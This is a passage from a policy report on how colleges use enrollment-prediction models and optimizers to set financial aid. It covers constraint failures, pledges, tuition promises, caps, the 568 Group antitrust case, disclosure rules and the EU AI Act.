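If the input does contain accepted loans, the score of 0.96 is weak evidence that the classifier captures how students respond to aid. The search changes merit and need-based awards but does not recalculate how much a student would borrow. The classifier would tend to predict that past borrowers enroll and non-borrowers do not, whatever the university offers them. But a student who received a larger grant might borrow less and be more likely to enroll. The predicted effects of all 235 schedules in the study would then be unreliable, and could be too high or too low. Retraining the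 classifier without this input would show how much its accuracy depends on it.

### Why a constraint can hold in the model and fail in practice

When a college sets a minimum number of low-income students in the optimizer, the minimum applies to predicted enrollment. The college finds out only in the fall whether enough of them enrolled.

In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) used a food aid problem to measure how much less accurate predictions become for the options an optimizer picks. Their program looked for the cheapest basket of food that met nutritional requirements and had a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the prediction models on 121,589 simulated baskets. Because they had written the palatability formula themselves, they could compare each chosen basket's predicted palatability with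 its true value.

In ordinary testing, the gradient boosting model had a mean squared error of 0.006, so it was typically off by about 0.08. On the baskets that the optimizer chose, the same model's mean squared error was 0.250, so it was typically off by about 0.5. A basket that just met the minimum according to the model could easily be close to inedible. The error was larger because the search for low cost led the optimizer to unusual combinations of food that were rare in the model's training data.

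When the researchers restricted the search to mixtures of baskets in the data, the error fell to 0.017. This restriction would protect a college from relying on predictions about awards it has never made. But it could rule out the $25,000 offer to the low-income student, unless the college had first tried such awards on a small scale.

Maragno and colleagues also tested a second remedy, requiring several models to agree. They trained 25 decision trees on different samples of the data. Requiring all 25 to predict an acceptable basket, instead of at least half, improved true palatability by 11.3 percent and raised the cost by 2.5 percent. A college could similarly require its minimum to hold in nine out of ten enrollment models, which would act as a safety margin.

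Most aid models assume that rival colleges' offers stay the same, which is another source of error. *College Admissions with Scholarship* (2026) shows mathematically how a new scholarship can backfire. The college may award it to a student it would have admitted anyway, while a student who would otherwise have come goes to a competitor. Under the study's assumptions, a college can be certain that a new scholarship won't weaken its intake academically only if all colleges rank applicants in the same order. The result is about academic merit, but a similar chain of decisions could undo a predicted gain in low-income enrollment. Phan and colleagues also warn that competitors watch what a college does and revise their own strategies, so it would have to repeat the optimization regularly.

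### Constraints protect only what they measure

Maragno and colleagues' other case shows what can happen when a constraint covers a total but not its parts. They designed chemotherapy treatments to maximize predicted survival while limiting side effects. One version limited only the overall rate of serious side effects, and the other limited each type separately. Nobody received the treatments, so the researchers estimated the results with a separate set of models.

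| Share of patient groups within the limit | Actual treatment | Overall limit only | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious side effect | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| Blood toxicity | 81% | 71% | 82% |
| Infection | 88% | 80% | 89% |

With only the overall limit, more groups met that limit, but blood toxicity and infection were worse than under the treatments doctors had actually used. Separate limits prevented this but reduced average predicted survival from 12.5 to 12.1 months, still longer than the 10.9 months for the actual treatments.

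Requiring a minimum number of Pell Grant recipients could fail in the same way. The cheapest way to meet the minimum is to enroll recipients with family incomes just below the cut-off, who need the least help, and to leave them with as much unmet need as they will tolerate. The poorest applicants and those just above the cut-off could both lose aid while the college met its target. A limit on unmet need would protect the recipients who enroll, and a separate minimum for the lowest incomes would protect the poorest applicants. Each additional constraint has its own shadow price, and with enough constraints the college may not be able to afford any aid schedule that meets them all.

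Some constraints make access harder to achieve. In the Washington search, no student could get a smaller merit award than a lower-ranked student, and Brookings reports a similar rule at Southern Illinois University. This rule is easy to explain to families, but it prevents a search from giving more merit aid to a lower-scoring student than to a higher-scoring one, even if the lower-scoring student would enroll only with the larger award.

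Maragno and colleagues have already built software that can put limits on predicted outcomes, which Bergman and colleagues' earlier software could not do. They tested it on Bergman and colleagues' scholarship problem. The problem as written did not include a minimum for low-income students, though adding one would have been a small change.

### Who sets the weights

Every method in this section needs someone to decide how much access is worth, and a formula can easily obscure that decision. In the Memphis study, Phan and colleagues chose weights of 1 for enrollment, 2 for revenue and 0.6 for unmet need after extensive experimentation. They caution that the weights do not show which goal counts most, because the outcomes are in different units. A trustee who saw only the weights could not tell how much revenue the formula treats as equal to one more student. It would be 50 cents if revenue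 were measured in dollars, but $500,000 if it were measured in millions of dollars.

The search produced 235 schedules, and the team picked out seven by requiring the aid budget to stay within 7 percent of its current level and average unmet need to rise by no more than $500. These two limits shaped the outcome as much as the weights did, and they are much easier for a board to understand and debate.

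Setting a minimum share also requires deciding what it should correct. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025), a French study of admission quotas for low-income students, compares applicants who hold need-based scholarships with those who do not. In 2016, scholarship holders were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rank high enough for a place in the preparatory classes that lead to France's elite colleges, but the gap disappeared among applicants with similar profiles. At engineering schools the gap was 8.7 points, and 6.1 points remained among applicants with similar profiles. Someone who wants equal treatment for equally qualified applicants would therefore see a reason for a quota only at the engineering schools, while someone who wants the intake to reflect the applicants would set one for both.

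A college can make such choices more openly by asking for several schedules and comparing them. In an undated call for bids listed on the procurement site BidNet Direct, a university required vendors to simulate alternative aid strategies and show the trade-offs between aid spending, net tuition revenue, academic quality and other goals. One alternative had to prioritize need-based aid, and vendors had to examine how it would affect the success of students from low-income backgrounds. The university did not commit to choosing that alternative, but its leaders would at least see how many low-income students were likely to enroll under each schedule and how much revenue the university would give up, so they could not later attribute the choice to the model.

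Brookings would keep need-based aid out of the optimizer, calling it "simply incompatible" with yield optimization. In its view, a college should base need-based awards only on a family's finances and on what would help the student succeed. It recommends constraints for merit scholarships, such as a rule that rejects schedules that would underrepresent local students. The Memphis study instead uses predicted enrollment to set both kinds of aid, and its best argument for doing so is that the two compete for the same money. Every affordable schedule it found moved money from merit aid to need-based aid. But a college could make that change to its budget without letting a student's predicted chance of enrolling affect any need-based award.

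## Rules and commitments outside the optimizer

Before anyone runs a model, a college can also settle part of its aid policy by making a public promise or reserving money for students with need. A state can impose rules on its public universities. These limits are harder to change during an admissions season than a software setting. But each covers only part of the policy, and a college short of revenue can adjust the rest.

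### Full-need pledges

A college that promises to meet full need cannot cut an admitted student's grant because a model predicts that the student will enroll anyway. It can still choose its own formula for need, which may set a higher family contribution than the federal formula does, and it may count loans and campus jobs toward meeting that need.

A college can also change whom it admits. Suppose it has $3 million for grants to a new class, and its low-income applicants need an average of $30,000 each. It can fund 100 of them. If the average need rises to $40,000, it can fund only 75, but it still keeps its promise to everyone it admits.

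Under need-blind admission, a college ignores ability to pay when choosing students, so it doesn't reject applicants for needing aid. But if the college also pledges to meet every student's full need, it can't be sure how large its aid bill will be, so mostly colleges with large endowments combine the two policies.

Students from families with incomes of $45,000 who get into the wealthiest private colleges, where full-need pledges are common, pay an average of $4,600 in tuition after discounts. That is less than students with that family income pay at any other type of college, according to Higher Ed Dive's summary of Levine's recent work. Levine also found that inflation-adjusted net tuition had fallen since 2019-20 across income levels and types of college, so pledges are not the only reason for lower prices. These figures leave out housing and food.

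The evidence on enrollment is weaker. *Kahlenberg in Inside Higher Ed* (2026) cites an analysis showing that Pell enrollment has risen at most of the highly selective colleges it examined since the Supreme Court barred them from considering race in 2023. Many of these colleges made their pledges long before the ruling, and the 2024 change in Pell eligibility explains much of the recent increase. The pledges probably did not start the increase, though they may have made it affordable for students.

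### Budgets reserved for need

A college or state can reserve money for students with need. Texas, for example, requires its public universities to set aside 15 percent of a portion of resident undergraduates' tuition. A college can't move reserved money into merit aid, but it can still choose which students with need receive it. It can favor those with higher academic rank, as EAB's sample grid does.

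Franklin & Marshall, a private liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, went further after 2008. It phased out merit scholarships for new students and roughly doubled its spending on need-based grants for each entering class. The money came from both the merit scholarships and donations. The share of entering students who received Pell Grants rose from about 5 percent in 2008 to about 17 percent in the early 2010s.

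Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because the federal government expanded the Pell program in those years and the number of recipients nationally grew by about half. If Franklin & Marshall had only kept pace with that growth, its share would have reached about 7.5 percent. The remaining gain is large, but the new aid policy may not explain all of it, because the college was also recruiting low-income students more actively.

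The college had enough applicants to fill its classes without merit scholarships. Denison, which had also rejected merit aid, brought it back after losing applicants to rivals.

### Caps on out-of-state students

Some public university systems limit the share of out-of-state students. The University of North Carolina system has long capped them at 18 percent of new freshmen on most of its campuses. The University of California adopted its first limit in 2017, also 18 percent, but let four campuses already above it keep their existing shares. Because residents pay much less tuition, the state later began paying the university to replace nonresidents with Californians at three of those campuses.

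The University of Wisconsin-Madison moved the other way. In 2015 its governing board dropped a percentage cap on nonresidents, and the university promised instead to enroll at least 3,600 state residents in each freshman class. The two kinds of rule can have very different effects. Suppose a university enrolls 4,100 residents and 900 nonresidents, so nonresidents make up 18 percent of the class. Under an 18 percent cap, it cannot add nonresidents without adding residents too. If it only has to enroll 4,100 residents, it can add 500 nonresidents, which raises their share to about 25 percent.

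Neither rule mentions income. A university can meet both by enrolling affluent residents, and it can charge the nonresidents it may still admit as much as they will pay. There seems to be no public study of how caps affect low-income enrollment. Research on displacement suggests caps would matter most at the most prestigious universities, where nonresidents may have taken residents' places, and do little elsewhere.

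The case against caps is mainly financial. If the state does not replace the out-of-state tuition a university loses under a cap, the university may raise tuition for residents or cut their grants. The cap could then reduce access for the low-income residents it was supposed to help.

### Free-tuition promises

In 2025 and 2026, many colleges promised free tuition to families with incomes below a fixed amount. Levine has long argued that high sticker prices deter students who could afford to attend with aid. In *Free Tuition Deals Most Effective as Marketing Strategies, Research Shows* (Sanchez, 2026), he called the promises a "one-sentence communication device" for telling families that college may cost less than they think. Many of the students covered would have received free tuition anyway but did not know it.

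*What do free tuition policies do?* (Levine, 2026) found that the students most likely to benefit have family incomes just below the income cutoff for free tuition. For example, suppose tuition is $9,000 and a college promises to pay whatever other grants do not cover. A very poor student with a $7,000 Pell Grant gets $2,000 from the college, while a student just below the cutoff who qualifies for no other grant gets the full $9,000.

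These tuition promises still leave colleges some discretion. Most exclude housing, food, books and travel, which can cost thousands of dollars a year. A college can also leave the income limit unchanged while wages rise, so fewer families qualify each year. And it can keep using a model to set awards for everyone above the limit.

Rice University's promise is unusually generous, and few colleges could afford it. Rice's sticker price is about $97,000, but the university covers tuition and living expenses for families with incomes under $100,000. Families with incomes under $200,000 get free tuition and may get other grants.

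A randomized experiment at the University of Michigan provides the best evidence that the message itself matters. The university mailed high-achieving, low-income students in the state a promise of four years' free tuition and fees if they were admitted. Most would have qualified for that much aid anyway. Among students who received the promise, 68 percent applied and 27 percent enrolled, compared with 26 and 12 percent of a control group. Most of the additional students would otherwise have attended a less selective college.

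Local and state programs offer similar evidence, although many cover community colleges, which rarely use aid leveraging. An evaluation of a program in Columbus, Ohio, found a large increase in college enrollment that lasted three years, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Columbus, Ohio, offered free community college to local grads* (2026). *Getting state 'free college' right* (Meyer and McMullen, 2026) concludes that state programs work best when they are generous and simple and include advising. It also recommends that states stop paying only what other grants leave uncovered, so that poor students can use their Pell Grants for living costs.

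A free-tuition promise can appeal even to a college that cares mostly about revenue. If most eligible students would have paid no tuition anyway, the promise costs little and brings in more applications.

### Colleges that do well by Pell recipients

Odle (2026) and two colleagues used data on 1,462 four-year colleges from 2015-16 to 2019-20 to identify 149 that did well on low-income students' enrollment, graduation and later earnings. Bay (2026), in *What Sets High-Performing Pell Colleges Apart?*, reports that an average of 76.5 percent of Pell recipients graduated at these colleges, 3.8 percentage points below the rate for other students. Across the whole sample, the median graduation rate for Pell recipients was 50 percent and the gap was 13 points.

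The researchers also checked whether colleges graduated more Pell recipients than their resources and student populations would predict. They concluded that money, selectivity and demographics do not easily explain the results. The list includes Harvard, the University of Texas at Austin and three for-profit colleges. Some of these colleges give grants only for need, and others give plenty of merit aid, so the list does not show that any one aid policy is best.

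A stricter definition of access gives a very different count. A University of Arkansas study required at least 34 percent of a college's students to have Pell Grants and 55 percent of them to graduate within six years. Rutgers' *How rare are colleges that enroll and graduate high shares of Pell* reports that only nine of 1,584 colleges met both thresholds. A state that rewarded colleges for access would have to choose between such definitions, and its choice would determine whether Harvard rated well or poorly.

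### Why colleges cannot agree to stop

Any college may drop merit aid on its own, but competing colleges that agree to drop it together risk breaking antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition.

Starting in 1958, the eight Ivy League universities and MIT met openly every year to decide how much each family should pay when a student was admitted to more than one of them. The Justice Department sued them in 1991. The Ivy League universities agreed to limits on the practice, and MIT settled two years later.

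In 1994, Congress created an antitrust exemption known as Section 568. NAICU's *Application of the Anti-Trust Laws to Awarding of Need-Based Educational Aid* reproduces its text, which let colleges agree to award aid "only on the basis of demonstrated financial need" and to use common principles for measuring that need. They could not agree on the award for a particular student, and every college in the agreement had to admit all its students need-blind.

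So for 28 years the law let colleges agree not to offer merit aid, but most of the colleges that qualified had little reason to offer it anyway. NAICU, the association of private nonprofit colleges, said the conditions were so restrictive that most colleges could not use the exemption. The exemption expired on September 30, 2022. Since then, the Yale Daily News (2022) noted, even the Ivy League universities face legal risk if they agree not to offer merit scholarships.

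In 2017 NAICU asked Congress for a five-year antitrust exemption covering all private nonprofit colleges. Supporters argued that competition forces colleges to discount at a loss and raise their sticker prices, and that talking to each other would let them do less of both. According to Higher Ed Dive, critics replied that colleges would use the exemption to raise prices and that students who were getting discounts would lose them.

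The record of the old antitrust exemption does not strongly support either side. A federal review was titled *Schools' Use of the Antitrust Exemption Has Not Significantly Affected College Affordability*. Rubio and Lee (2022), two Republican senators who wanted to end the exemption, noted that the endowments of 17 universities that used it had grown from about $21 billion to $233 billion since 1994. Investment returns could explain much of that growth, so it is poor evidence that the universities overcharged anyone.

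A simple agreement to end merit aid would free up money but would not require colleges to spend it on poorer students. Congress could make that requirement a condition of a new exemption, for example by having each college maintain its total grant spending.

### The lawsuit over a shared aid formula

The colleges that used the exemption formed the 568 Presidents Group, which developed a common method for estimating what families could pay. The price-fixing suit that former students filed against Cornell and 16 other universities in January 2022 concerns this method. The students allege that it reduced competition over aid and raised the net price for aid recipients. If they are right, cooperation among colleges that gave aid based on need still hurt students who needed aid.

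The exemption has not protected the universities so far. Four of the five remaining defendants said they had admitted students need-blind. Judge Matthew Kennelly rejected this defense because other members of the group might not have done so, and the exemption "protects agreements, not individual universities," according to Beecher Local's *Elite private colleges can't cap off price-fixing collusion class action* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies*, a lawyer for the University of Pennsylvania, a defendant, called the exemption "somewhat illusory."

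Kennelly's ruling, issued on January 12, 2026, sent the case toward trial without deciding whether the universities broke the law. The students will have to show that the agreement harmed competition. Their expert estimated that it had inflated prices for two decades, which the universities dispute. Kennelly also observed that a student with a disappointing award has no reason to suspect it should have been larger, and that the universities may not have known whether their agreement did any harm.

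In June Kennelly let the students sue as a class. Higher Ed Dive reports that the potential damages rose from $100,000 to at least $1.7 billion, based on the defendants' estimate of 220,000 class members. Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al* gives the class size as 74,000. The universities that have settled agreed to pay nearly $320 million in total. Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and Pennsylvania have not settled.

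In August an appeals court agreed to review whether Kennelly had properly examined the students' statistical model before certifying the class. The universities say the model counted some students who paid no tuition as overcharged. The trial had been due to start in early November, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026). Kennelly postponed it until the review is over, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*.

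Whatever the outcome, the case adds to the reasons the Justice Department's 2013 inquiry gave college presidents not to discuss aid policy with competitors. A state can still set a single aid policy for all its public universities, since it does not need them to agree among themselves.

### Keeping predictions out of some decisions

Alex Engler, who wrote the Brookings report on enrollment algorithms, would keep enrollment predictions out of both admission decisions and need-based aid. Colleges could still use the predictions to plan housing and courses and to set merit scholarships. Engler also wants colleges to estimate how many students would stay and graduate under each award schedule. One study he cites found that an additional $1,000 in unsubsidized loans made low-income students more than 5 percent less likely to graduate.

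The rule on need-based aid would be hard to enforce. Private colleges can relabel many merit awards as need-based and vice versa, so a college could move the grants it wants to optimize into the merit budget, leaving less money protected by the rule.

Giving up optimization could be expensive for a financially weak college. Suppose optimizing its need-based grants earns a college an extra $300,000, leaving it with a surplus of $100,000. If it stops, it runs a deficit of $200,000. A rule that applied to every college would probably cost it less than stopping alone, because its rivals would lose the same advantage, but some colleges might still close. Their low-income students would have to find places elsewhere.

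Engler suggests that lawmakers could deal with the underlying incentive by funding public colleges better and requiring them to lower tuition. Engler expects this to push down prices at private colleges too. That would help students, but it would also take revenue from the private colleges closest to insolvency.

### Disclosure and price transparency

Engler also recommends that states require public universities to document how they use enrollment algorithms, and commission independent reviews where the share of need met is falling. Some states already collect related data. Virginia requires an annual report on the recruitment, retention and graduation of Pell-eligible students at public institutions that receive certain state grants, according to the Virginia General Assembly. The report can show that access is getting worse, but not whether an aid model contributed.

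Vendors can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and rival colleges might use published award grids to match each other's prices. Reports on average awards and unmet need for each income group would reveal less to competitors and still show who is losing aid. Small colleges would need money or staff to produce these reports, which is one reason to begin with large public universities.

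Price transparency proposals are aimed at families. The Understanding the True Cost of College Act, which members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2012, would require colleges to use standard terms and a standard format in their aid offers. Many colleges also offer calculators that estimate a family's price before it applies. *A Student Aid Expert Peels Back the Curtain on College Financing* (Alonso, 2026) recounts that Levine founded one such service, MyinTuition, after struggling as a parent to work out what college would cost.

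Clearer prices would help families compare offers and might encourage more low-income students to apply, but they would not change how a college sets those prices. The University of Maine published its out-of-state discounts openly, and its aid still shifted toward students without need.

The Student Protection and Success Act, a 2026 bill, would make colleges pay the government part of the cost when former students do not repay federal loans, and would reward colleges with better repayment, particularly those that serve low- and moderate-income students, according to NASFAA's *Legislative Tracker*. Colleges with repayment rates of 15 percent or less could lose access to federal student aid for at least three years. A college would then have a reason to avoid filling its class with heavy borrowers. It could do this by offering larger grants or by enrolling fewer poor students, and the rewards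 matter because they would discourage the second option.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers aid models

In 2021, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, Brookings reported that the European Commission considered enrollment algorithms high-risk. The final law, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to determine access or admission to educational institutions or to assign people to them. Providers of high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks and allow for human oversight.

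A model that helps decide whom to admit would fit this description, but it is less clear whether the law covers a model that sets scholarships for admitted students. For a student who cannot enroll without $25,000 in aid, the award determines access. But the law has separate entries for credit scores and public benefits, which suggests that "access" does not include every decision about money. It is also debatable whether a simple logistic regression counts as AI under the law.

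The law doesn't apply to most American colleges, because it covers only systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A US state could adopt a similar rule and name scholarship models explicitly. Colleges would then have to record what their models optimize, though they could still choose revenue as the objective. Vendors would probably pass the cost of compliance on to the colleges.
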